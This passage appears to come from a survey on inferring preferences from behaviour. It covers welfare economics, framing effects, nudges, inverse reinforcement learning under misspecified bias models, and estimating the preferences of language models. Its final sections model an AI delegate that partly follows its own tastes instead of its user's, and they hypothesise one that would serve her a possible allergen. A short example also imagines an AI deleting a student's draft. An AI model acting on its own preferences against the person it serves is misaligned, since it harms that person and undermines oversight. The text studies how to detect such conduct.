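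This approach avoids the theorem by defining what is good for people in terms of their choices. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* counts it as an advantage that the approach needs no "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying objectives. But if Ana orders the burger from every menu out of habit, the approach ranks the burger highest. For an observer who thinks that preferences are something more than choices, the definition still contains the assumption that people don't consistently choose against their preferences.

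The observer also has to decide which choices to count. Suppose someone chooses fruit over cake when ordering a day ahead, but cake over fruit when it is time to eat. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation didn't affect it. Others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. We could ask the person to decide which choice should count, but they would have to decide in advance, and the dispute is over whether to trust choices made in advance.

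Bernheim and Rangel do suggest one reason to leave a choice out, which is that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. We shouldn't infer from this that they want to be hit by a car. A simple test of what someone knew, or even a brain scan, can provide evidence that they overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that someone makes while misunderstanding the options, and that conflicts with choices they make without such a misunderstanding. This covers Ana's choice when she wrongly thinks the burgers have sold out, but not a habit she follows with full knowledge of the menu.

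Chambers and Hayashi prefer to settle conflicts by weighing the choices against each other. They start from the principle that if two sets of choices each support x over y, the combined set should too. Together with some further conditions, this means that an option's score has to be

score of x = sum over situations of [weight of x in that situation × how often the person chooses x there]

The friend in the earlier example picks x from x and y, but y from x, y and z. The observer will conclude that x is the better present if they give more weight to the direct comparison, and that y is if they give more weight to the larger menu. Chambers and Hayashi describe the weights as a "prior view" about how much each choice matters. The observer can't get these weights from the friend's choices, but anyone who disagrees with the result can see which numbers to dispute.

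### People whose choices don't depend on the frame

An observer often sees each person choose only once, and so can't tell whose choices would conflict. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what the observer can still learn from a large group. They define a frame as a feature of the situation that affects choices but has no bearing on what people prefer. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

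Goldin and Reck assume that people who would choose the same thing under both policies prefer what they choose. They also assume that customers face one policy or the other at random, and that a default only pulls people towards itself. The 40% who opt in go against the default, so they would share their data under either policy. The 35% who opt out would likewise refuse under either policy. That makes 75% of customers consistent, and 40/75 of them, or about 53%, prefer to share.

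The other 25% go along with whatever the default is, so their choices don't show what they prefer. Depending on how many of them want to share, between 40% and 65% of all customers do, so the observer can't tell which side has a majority. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck suggest assuming that inconsistent people have the same preferences as consistent people with similar observable characteristics. Another option is to vary something that affects how carefully people choose but not what they want, such as time pressure, and see how their choices change. When they applied their methods to pension plans, they concluded that under plausible assumptions most employees prefer to be enrolled, though those likely to leave the firm within two years tended not to.

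The assumption that nobody reacts against the default matters a lot. Suppose 60% of customers share their data under each policy, so there seems to be no framing effect. Of all customers, 30% could always share, 10% never share, 30% share only when the default is not to share, and 30% share only when the default is to share. If everyone who switches would rather keep their data private, then 70% of customers prefer privacy, even though 60% share under each policy. Goldin and Reck prove that such reversals are possible if some people react against the default.

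They also acknowledge that their central assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every frame. Someone who never reads privacy notices and always clicks the blue button may look consistent. Here too, the observer has to assume something about mistakes before seeing any choices, although this assumption is much weaker than a full model of how people choose.

### What a nudge requires

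A nudge changes how options are presented, without removing any, to help people choose better. Examples include setting a default and putting the healthier food first in a cafeteria. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2015) ask when people's choices could show that a nudge is an improvement. They give the observer a big advantage by assuming that it knows exactly how each frame, or way of presenting the options, distorts each possible preference ranking.

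Sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben ranks curry first, then burger, pasta and salad, but takes whichever of his top two comes first on the menu. This is a form of Simon's satisficing rule. By shuffling the menu, the observer can learn that curry and burger are both good enough for him, but no order will reveal which he likes better, which is the one thing the observer needs to know to choose the best order.

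Suppose instead that Ben orders through an app that shows two dishes on each of two screens. He takes the best available dish on the first screen, and goes to the second only if nothing on the first is available. When the burger and pasta are on the first screen, his orders as dishes run out show that he prefers the burger to pasta and curry to salad. When the burger and salad are on the first screen, his orders show that he prefers the burger to salad and curry to pasta. Burger and curry must therefore be his top two, so the app should put them on the first screen. The observer can identify this as the best nudge without learning which of the two Ben prefers.

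In general, Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data can reveal the best frame if and only if enough data can also reveal the person's whole ranking. For some choice rules, including Ben's habit of taking the first dish that is good enough, observers can't even establish that one frame is worse than another. The same is true when there are two options and people always take the default, which makes it hard to justify automatic pension enrolment by what employees choose. Even where the ranking can be found, the number of observations needed grows, in the worst case, with the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four dishes but more than three million for ten.

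The two versions of Ben could be hard to tell apart by his orders, since in both he often takes a good dish that comes up early and misses a better one. To tell which model is right, the observer needs other evidence, such as where Ben looks or which pages he opens. Benkert and Netzer argue that any link between choice and welfare depends on a conjecture that goes beyond choice data, even in standard economics, where the conjecture is that people make no mistakes.

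### Whether there is an error-free ranking to find

People may not have a set of true preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good psychological or philosophical reason to accept that picture.

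The planner-reward decomposition has a similar structure, with a reward function at the centre and a planner around it. Suppose Ana takes whichever dish is at the front of the counter, the burger or the salad. She may have no view about burgers and salads apart from how they strike her on the day. The dishes also have to be somewhere, so an economist who treats their position as a distortion, and asks what she would take without it, may be asking a question that has no answer. If so, no planner-reward pair is the true one, because however much evidence the observer has, there is no ranking for its attribution to match.

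Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that the idea of correcting preferences can make sense without an inner rational agent. The argument relies on a distinction between procedural rationality, which is roughly about how a person reasons, and structural rationality, which is roughly about whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural reading, Ana's corrected preferences are the ones she would have if she made her attitudes coherent, so they needn't already exist in her head.

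This answers the psychological objection, but there may still be more than one way for Ana to become coherent. She could decide to rank burgers above salads wherever they are, or salads above burgers, and either ranking would end the conflict. If nothing else she cares about favours one ranking over the other, an assistant that picks one for her is not discovering a preference she already had.

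## What happens when the assumed model of mistakes is wrong

Suppose Ana eats a dessert that is worth 10 to her now and has a health cost tomorrow. If she gives tomorrow the same weight as today, the cost must be below 10, or she would not have eaten it. If she counts tomorrow's costs at half their size, the cost could be anything below 20.

An assistant that plans her meals needs to know which model is right. If the later harm is 18, the dessert leaves her 8 worse off, but an assistant that assumes she has no bias will keep serving it. If the later harm is 6 and she has no bias, an assistant that thinks she halves future harms might hide a dessert that is good for her. Watching her eat it again wouldn't show which model is right, because she would eat it under either one.

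Since behaviour can't reveal preferences unless the observer assumes something about mistakes, it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

An observer can consider several biases at once and look for the combinations of bias and preference that best explain a person's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. It models time inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d time steps away by 1 + k × d, where k is how strongly the person discounts the future. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

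If k is 1 and each step is a day, Ana halves tomorrow's costs, as in the dessert example. The formula also predicts what she would choose a day ahead. With a health cost of 18,

value when the dessert is in front of her = 10 − 18/2 = 1

value the day before = 10/2 − 18/3 = −1

so she plans to skip the dessert and then eats it. She would reverse herself like this for any cost between 15 and 20. An observer who sees both choices can therefore narrow the range a lot, while a model without bias can explain the reversal only as chance.

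Some people anticipate that they will abandon their plans. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. She is naive, meaning that she expected to stick to her plan. Her route would make little sense if she had wanted donuts from the start, because another branch of the same shop was closer. Beth is sophisticated, meaning that she knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

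The observer starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, calculates how likely the observed route is under each combination, and updates by Bayes' rule. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. If the observer doesn't know what the person believed, it has more explanations to consider. For example, Beth might have taken the longer route to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

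Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. They told 120 people that the traveller knew all the restaurants and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this information. For both routes, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency both in people's explanations and in the model.

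In a third experiment, 50 people saw a traveller go to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the traveller preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. But the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. Because the traveller was fictional, Evans and colleagues could check whether the model matched the participants' judgments, but not whether the model or the participants were right.

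### When a bias helps the observer

Researchers can get around this problem by simulating the chooser, because then they set the preferences themselves. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started with a perfectly rational chooser and changed one part of its planning at a time. For example, some choosers overrated the chance of good outcomes, and others looked only a few steps ahead.

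The observer first had the correct model of each bias. In 20 randomly generated environments, every bias except one had some strength at which the observer, given enough data, learned more from the biased chooser than from the rational one. The exception was a bias that exaggerates losses and shrinks large amounts.

For example, suppose the observer knows that the dessert has a health cost of 18 and wants to know whether Ana values eating it at 5 or 10. If she has no bias, she refuses it either way. If she gives future costs half their weight, she refuses it at 5 and eats it at 10, so the observer can tell from her choice which value is right.

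The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Converted from log loss, the observer's typical probability for the true reward function was 50% after it watched drivers who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, the same as guessing.

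The observer has to know about the chooser's bias to benefit from it. When it wrongly assumed that a biased chooser followed the Luce rule, it could end up less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted chooser takes a small reward nearby because it never considers a larger one further away. An observer that assumes the Luce rule concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

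Chan and colleagues also found that an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed the Luce rule. In Ana's case, if the observer thinks she counts tomorrow's costs at two thirds of their size, when she counts them at half, it will put the cost of the dessert below 15. That is wrong if the cost is 18, but less wrong than putting it below 10.

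### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have also tried to learn them from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An AI system that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

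Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate a chooser's whole way of planning. They assumed the chooser plans the same way in similar tasks, but this doesn't rule out someone who tries to get the lowest reward, so they needed a further assumption. One method used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the chooser plans, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate perfect planning, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples.

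They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated chooser in 14-by-14 grids. Six chose without noise, of which one was perfectly rational and five were biased, and the other six were noisy versions of the same choosers. The scores show how much of the maximum reward someone would get by acting on the inferred rewards:

| Observer's method | Average over all twelve choosers | Perfectly rational chooser |
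|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 67% | 87% |
| Network that assumes noisy choice | 80% | 74% |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 90% | 87% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 86% | 89% |
| The same network without that starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect choice | 72% | 98% |

Learning people's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was smaller than the loss from planning with an approximate network. That loss reflects the networks of 2019, and better ones might reduce it. Researchers would still need either to assume that people are close to rational or to know some of their rewards.

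The full results also suggest that noise did more damage than bias. The exact calculation scored between 87% and 99% for the five biased choosers without noise, and beat both learning methods for each of them, even though it ignored their biases. For two of the noisy choosers it scored only about 9%. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring a bias did little harm here because a biased chooser usually still reached the best square eventually, and knowing which square was best was enough to score well. An assistant can't learn Ana's best diet this way if she always gives in to the dessert.

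### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model of human choice will never be exactly right. So it matters whether the preferences inferred with a nearly correct model are also nearly correct.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed choice rule can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. In their worst case, people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of choices and any assumed rule, however small an error we allow in that rule, there is a true rule within that error for which the squared distance between the best-fitting rewards and the true rewards is more than half the largest possible.

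The proof changes the person's choice probabilities only at the recorded choices. When the options form a continuous range, this barely changes the person's overall choice rule but completely changes which rewards best explain the record. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since a real bias would have to line up with the data by coincidence.

They also give a condition that rules it out, called strong log-concavity. If raising the value of chocolate has led someone to prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. Under this condition,

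average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice rule

where c is larger if the choice probabilities depend more sharply on the rewards. The error in the choice rule is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The condition sounds mild, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

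The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If the observer gets only the discount factor wrong, Hong and colleagues show that

error in the choice rule ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × gap between the discount factors / [(1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor)]

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 7.3. If a person always took the same action and an observer thought all four were equally likely, the observer's error would be only 1.4.

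Their experiments were more encouraging. The inferred rewards became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to the true one, both in grids and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their combined play, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The observer's estimate of where the pad was improved as the assumed model changed. If the players were trying to land on the pad, this tested the estimate against a known goal. But the observer had to find only one number, which is much easier than working out what somebody wants in general.

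### Errors of order and errors of strength

Squared distance is a poor way to compare preferences. Suppose one reward function gives an action 0.01, another gives it −0.01, and both give the alternative 0. The distance between them is very small, but only the first favors the action. If they instead gave the action 1 and 100, the distance would be large even though both would favor it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this objection to the results of Hong and colleagues.

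In earlier work, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness by what the rewards imply about decisions. Suppose the observer assumes the choice rule f, but the person follows g. With unlimited data, the observer will settle on rewards for which

f(attributed rewards) = g(actual rewards)

The rule f is robust to this error if every pair of reward functions that satisfies the equation is equivalent, f gives equivalent rewards when it is the correct rule, and f can produce any behaviour that g can.

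The attributed and actual rewards can be equivalent by two standards. The weaker one requires only that they have the same best behaviour. The stronger one requires that they rank all policies (complete plans of action) in the same order. Because a policy can leave some decisions to chance, the stronger standard also requires the relative strengths of the preferences to match.

If the observer assumes perfect choice, no error is allowed on either standard. The Luce rule allows some error. Suppose the observer assumes this rule and values each action as if the person will choose perfectly afterwards. The observer will then identify the best behaviour if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often in every situation. To get the order of all policies right, the observer must be correct about everything except the noise parameter β.

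Suppose Ana ranks pasta first, then salad, then burger, but the smell of the grill tempts her. She orders pasta 60% of the time, the burger 25% and the salad 15%. An observer that assumes the Luce rule will correctly order pasta for her, but will order the burger instead of the salad when the pasta runs out. If the smell were strong enough to make the burger her most common order, the observer would get even her favourite wrong.

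For choices from one menu, an observer that assumes the Luce rule can make these errors:

| How the person really chooses | Favourite | Order of the other options | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the Luce rule, with a different β | Right | Right | Right |
| Better options are always likelier, but the Luce formula is wrong | Right | Right | Can be wrong |
| The best option is likeliest, and the others can be in any order | Right | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
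| Temptation or habit makes a worse option likeliest | Wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

Preferences are harder to infer from choices over time. Skalse and Abate show that none of the usual models is robust, even by the weaker standard, if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about the results of actions. In 2022 they expected a nearly correct discount factor to still lead to roughly correct rewards, but in 2024 they showed that this isn't guaranteed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one.

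In the gym example, the extra rewards cancel out at Ana's discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.89 they make joining and staying look better by about 0.9. That may not matter much, but these rewards came from giving membership a potential of only 10. With a potential of 1,000, they would still cancel out at 0.9, but at 0.89 they would make joining and staying look better by about 91. Since the potential has no upper limit, even a very small error in the discount factor can have a large effect.

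Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also matter. If Ana chooses pasta over salad 50.1% of the time, a month of orders could easily suggest that she prefers salad. Skalse and Abate use a measure that ignores the overall size of the rewards, so it can count this mistake as a complete reversal of her preferences. The mistake would be harmless if she hardly cares which she gets, but not if she cares a lot and chooses very carelessly.

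These results describe the worst case over every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues instead assume that only one reward function best fits the choices, which excludes the extra rewards in the gym example. A slightly wrong discount factor may therefore do little harm if the observer already knows a lot about the person's rewards. But if the observer is wrong about those rewards, it may have ruled out the true ones.

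### Telling language models what to prefer

Researchers can tell a language model what to prefer, then check whether they can infer those preferences from its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) did this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models played three games in which they could contribute to a shared fund, pay to avoid a shared loss, or draw on a shared resource. Prompts described in words how much the models should care about money, equality and the environment, and whose money should count. The researchers had a numerical target for 23 of these prompts.

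They estimated each model's preferences together with possible flaws in its decisions, including noise, heavy discounting, planning only one step ahead and repeating its last action. The estimated preferences correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. In a separate set of 15 choice tasks, the correlation was 0.83.

The estimates were most accurate for extreme preferences about equality. When the targets were −1 (seeking inequality) and 1 (avoiding it), the average estimates in the games were −0.99 and 0.98. Moderate preferences were harder to tell apart. When the targets for the weight on money were one third and one half, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48. The estimates therefore reflected broad priorities better than exact strengths, but not in every game. When the prompt asked a model to care only about the environment (a target of 1), the average estimate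 was 0.88 in the shared-fund game and 0.99 in the shared-loss game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

The prompts don't provide a known standard, as a simulated chooser's rewards do, because a model may not have adopted the preferences it was asked to have. An estimate of 0.42 could mean that the model didn't follow the prompt or that the inference went wrong. In the shared-resource game, taking less can both protect the environment and increase a player's own earnings, so choices there may not separate the two motives well.

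Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at the ones given in the prompts and estimated only the flaws in the decisions. This predicted new choices less accurately than estimating both, so the models' preferences may have differed somewhat from those in the prompts. But if the list of flaws was incomplete, the estimated preferences could have improved the predictions by compensating for the missing flaws. The researchers acknowledge that estimating preferences and flaws together doesn't separate them uniquely.

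Without any instructions about what to prefer, the models seemed to value their partner's money about as much as their own in the separate choice tasks, but seemed to give it almost no weight in the games. In all three games, the models also earned more for themselves than estimates from the choice tasks predicted. This last comparison used only the final round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain the difference.

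## What a delegate's choices reveal about the person it acts for

Suppose Ana goes to lunch with colleagues and orders one dish for everyone to share. Her order depends on what she likes, what she thinks they like and how much she wants to please them. Anyone who uses the café's log to learn what her colleagues prefer has to separate these three influences. The same problem arises when someone tries to learn what Ana prefers from the orders of an assistant that chooses for her.

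Alon and Lehrer (2020), in *Subjective utilitarianism*, model a person whose preferences change with the company she is in. They give axioms under which she values an option by

value of x in company = own utility of x + sum over everyone present of [utility she ascribes to that person for x]

Ana's own utility stays the same whoever is there, and so does the utility she ascribes to each colleague. In this example, she eats with Ben, with another colleague called Chloe, or with both:

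| | Ana's own utility | Ascribed to Ben | Ascribed to Chloe | Total with Ben | Total with Chloe | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pasta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Burger | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

She orders salad when she is alone, pasta with Ben, and the burger with Chloe or with both of them.

Ben and Chloe make no choices here. The utilities in their columns come only from Ana's choices, so they describe what Ana thinks her colleagues prefer. If Ben hates burgers but has never told her, his dislike doesn't change any number in the table.

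The utilities ascribed to Ana's colleagues also depend on how much she cares about pleasing them. If she cares a lot about pleasing Ben and thinks he mildly prefers pasta, she will order just as she would if she cared less and thought he strongly preferred it. She may also change her order in company for reasons unrelated to her colleagues' tastes. If she does so to look healthy in front of Chloe, the formula will count that as Chloe's taste.

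### What her choices pin down

Even Ana's view of what Ben likes is hard to recover if he is the only person she eats with. Her choices among gambles can reveal her own utilities and her totals with Ben, but the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Doubling the totals with Ben to 6, 8 and 5 fits all her choices equally well. Subtracting her own utilities then leaves 3 for salad, 6 for pasta and 5 for the burger, so she seems to think Ben likes pasta best, although in the table he likes the burger best.

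A second colleague can settle this. Because the formula counts Ana's own utility once at every lunch,

total with both + total alone = total with Ben + total with Chloe

If there are at least four dishes, and none of the three utility functions is a combination of the others, only one choice of relative units makes this equation hold. The ascribed utilities are then fixed, except that the observer can choose one unit for all three and a zero point for each. The observer could say that Ana acts as if Chloe cares more than Ben about getting a burger, but couldn't tell whether Chloe actually does.

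Alon and Lehrer, in *Cardinality and Utilitarianism through social interactions*, reach a similar result for the preferences of groups. Their axioms relate each group's preferences to those of the smaller groups inside it. From these axioms they derive a utility scale for each member and show that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The weights could differ between groups, but one more axiom and a mild independence condition make them the same in every group. Alon (2021), presenting the work at a seminar, noted that social interactions determine some, but not all, comparisons between people.

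The formula can also be tested, because some choices would contradict it. Suppose Ana prefers salad when she is alone, but orders the burger with only Ben and with only Chloe. Under the formula, she must also order the burger with both, because each colleague's influence alone was enough to outweigh her own taste. But if she orders salad with each colleague separately, she won't necessarily order it with both. If she prefers salad by 4 and thinks each of them prefers the burger by 3, she will order salad with either one and the burger with both.

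That second pattern doesn't break the extended Pareto property, although it may seem to. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* uses this natural principle about groups to derive additive rules. Under this principle, if two groups with no members in common both prefer x to y, the combined group does too. Ana is at both lunches, so the two groups overlap and the principle doesn't apply.

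### When the other people's preferences are known

Alon and Lehrer's formula resembles a result that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, but Harsanyi started from different information. His theorem takes each person's preferences as given and derives how a society or planner that respects them must rank the options. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, note that the argument requires both individual and social preferences to satisfy expected utility theory. It also requires a Pareto condition, under which the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

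*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* uses an example with two people to show why only total utility matters to a planner. Suppose the planner doesn't mind which of them gets a utility of 2 and which gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide is then as good as either outcome. Each person is indifferent between that coin toss and a certain utility of 1, so the planner must be too. Giving one person 2 and the other 0 is therefore as good as giving both 1.

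The weights in this example are equal because the planner doesn't mind who gets what. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't identify the weights, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, and their size depends on how we scale each person's utility. That paper studies relative utilitarianism, which sets the utility of each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0 before adding the utilities. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* instead uses two options that everyone ranks the same way, and sets the worse one to 0 and the better one to 1.

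To compare Ana with Harsanyi's planner, an observer needs to see what she chooses when alone and in different company, and what Ben and Chloe choose for themselves among the same dishes and gambles. The observer can then check a Pareto condition using the colleagues' actual preferences instead of Ana's beliefs about them. If Ben and Chloe are each indifferent between two options, and Ana is too when she orders only for herself, she should also be indifferent when she orders for all three. If she isn't, her order reflects something besides their actual preferences, such as a mistake about what Ben likes.

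The preferences ascribed to Ben can be wrong even if she passes this test. Suppose her orders with him follow one and a half times her own utility plus Ben's actual utility. She passes because this is a weighted sum of actual utilities. But the formula counts her own utility only once, so the extra half is included in the utility she ascribes to Ben. If she prefers salad to the burger by 4 and he prefers the burger by 1, she ascribes to him a preference for salad of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. She may think that he shares her tastes, or she may give her own tastes more weight when he is there. Her choices can't show which explanation is correct, but Ben's choices show that the ascribed preference is wrong.

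Choices are usually noisy, so an observer may have only frequencies to compare. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) states a Pareto condition for this case. If everyone picks x from a menu more than twice as often as y, the planner choosing for the group must pick x at least twice as often as y. The same applies to any other linear constraint that everyone's choice frequencies satisfy. For a menu of two, the planner's frequencies must therefore lie within the range of the individuals' frequencies. If Ana picks pasta over the burger 75% of the time when alone, and Ben picks it 80% of the time, then Ana should order pasta for the two of them between 75% and 80% of the time. An observer can check this without estimating anyone's utilities.

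### An AI delegate with preferences of its own

An AI system that orders for Ana could also have tastes of its own, in the sense that it would favour some dishes even if it were not acting for anyone. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks what its choices then reveal. The Luce Alignment Model treats them as a mixture:

P(delegate chooses x) = α × P(person chooses x) + (1 − α) × P(delegate would choose x on its own)

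The person and the delegate on its own both follow the Luce rule, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. Suleymanov writes the rule in a simpler form than the exponential one. Each option has a positive number, which Suleymanov calls its utility, and the probability of choosing an option is proportional to that number.

A delegate's compliance, α, is the probability that it follows Ana on a given occasion. Its alignment is how similar its own utilities are to hers. A delegate with very different tastes can still order well if its compliance is high. If it is perfectly aligned, it will order as Ana would whatever its compliance.

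Suleymanov's main example has three options, which could be Ana's three dishes. An analyst sees how often she and her assistant choose each one from each menu:

| Menu | Ana | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, pasta, burger | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Salad, pasta | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| Salad, burger | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Pasta, burger | 2/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15 |

The assistant orders salad and pasta equally often when there is a burger on the menu, and its choices from this full menu alone suggest that it doesn't care what it orders. Without the burger, it orders pasta slightly more often than salad. A single Luce rule can't produce this change in the odds, but a mixture of two can, because removing the burger affects them differently.

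The analyst uses this to calculate compliance. Let S be the full menu and T the menu of salad and pasta. The assistant's own instability measures how much its odds change between them:

own instability = P(salad from S) × P(pasta from T) − P(pasta from S) × P(salad from T)

= 1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

The composite instability replaces one probability in each product with Ana's. There are two ways to do this, and the analyst adds them:

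composite instability = [1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5] + [1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15] = −3/45 + 5/45 = 2/45

Compliance is the first divided by the second, so

α = (1/45) / (2/45) = 1/2

The division works because a Luce rule has no instability of its own. When we put the mixture into the two formulas, only the terms that combine Ana's rule with the assistant's remain. These terms have a factor of α × (1 − α) in the own instability and 1 − α in the composite, so dividing the first by the second leaves α.

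The analyst can now subtract Ana's part. The assistant orders salad from the full menu a third of the time. On a quarter of all occasions, it orders salad because it is following Ana's tastes, which it does half the time. The remaining twelfth comes from the half of occasions when it follows its own tastes, so on its own it would order salad a sixth of the time. The same calculation gives a third for pasta and a half for the burger. The assistant's utilities for salad, pasta and the burger are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, while Ana's are 3 : 2 : 1. The assistant seemed indifferent, but its own ranking is the reverse of Ana's.

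This calculation uses exact probabilities. Estimating them from a real log would take many orders, because the assistant's share of salad among its salad and pasta orders differs by only 3 percentage points between the two menus. The analyst would need about 2,200 orders from each menu for that difference to be twice its standard error. The analyst can find a rougher upper limit on compliance with much less data. A delegate that follows Ana with probability α must choose each dish at least α times as often as she does. Ana chooses salad from the full menu half the time and the assistant chooses it a third of the time, so the assistant's compliance can't be above two thirds.

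### When compliance is zero

If the delegate's choices differ from Ana's but its odds never depend on the menu, α must be 0 under the model, meaning that the delegate ignores her. But some delegates that don't fit the model would produce the same data.

Suppose an assistant wants only to order what Ana would, but has her tastes backwards and thinks they are 1 : 2 : 3. It follows a single Luce rule, so its odds are stable, but they differ from hers. The analyst will conclude that it ignores her completely and follows its own tastes. Choices alone can't distinguish this assistant from one that doesn't care what Ana wants, but better information about her would fix only the assistant that is mistaken about her tastes.

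An assistant that compromises would look the same. Alon and Lehrer's decision maker adds up utilities and then chooses, while Suleymanov's delegate follows either the person's tastes or its own each time. If the assistant gave equal weight to Ana's tastes and its own, and then applied the Luce rule once, it would order pasta about 37% of the time from the full menu and each of the others about 32%. Its odds of choosing one dish over another would again be the same on every menu, so the analyst would put its compliance at 0, even though it takes her preferences into account in every order.

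A delegate that sometimes follows a mistaken picture of Ana and sometimes its own tastes is easier to detect. Suleymanov's model requires the ratio of the two instabilities to be the same for every pair of options and menus where the analyst can calculate it. If neither part of the mixture is Ana's true choice rule, the ratio will usually vary when there are four or more options. The analyst would then know that the model is wrong, but not which part of it.

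### When the delegate chooses exactly as the person would

If the assistant chooses each option as often as Ana does on every menu, the analyst can recover her utilities but not the assistant's. The assistant may share her tastes and comply to any degree, or it may comply fully whatever its own tastes are.

The difference matters if anything later changes how closely the assistant follows Ana. If the assistant shares her tastes, its orders stay the same when its compliance drops from 100% to 90%. But if on its own it would order the curry that may contain something she is allergic to nearly every day, the same drop means it orders that curry about once every ten days. Suleymanov therefore treats perfect alignment and perfect compliance as very different cases, even though they produce identical choices.

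### When only the delegate's choices are on record

Often nobody records what the person would have chosen, because she has handed the choice over entirely. Suleymanov calls this the field setting and proves that an analyst can recover both the person's and the delegate's utilities when there are at least four options and the delegate's odds vary with the menu. The result is generic, meaning it fails only for coincidental values of the utilities and compliance.

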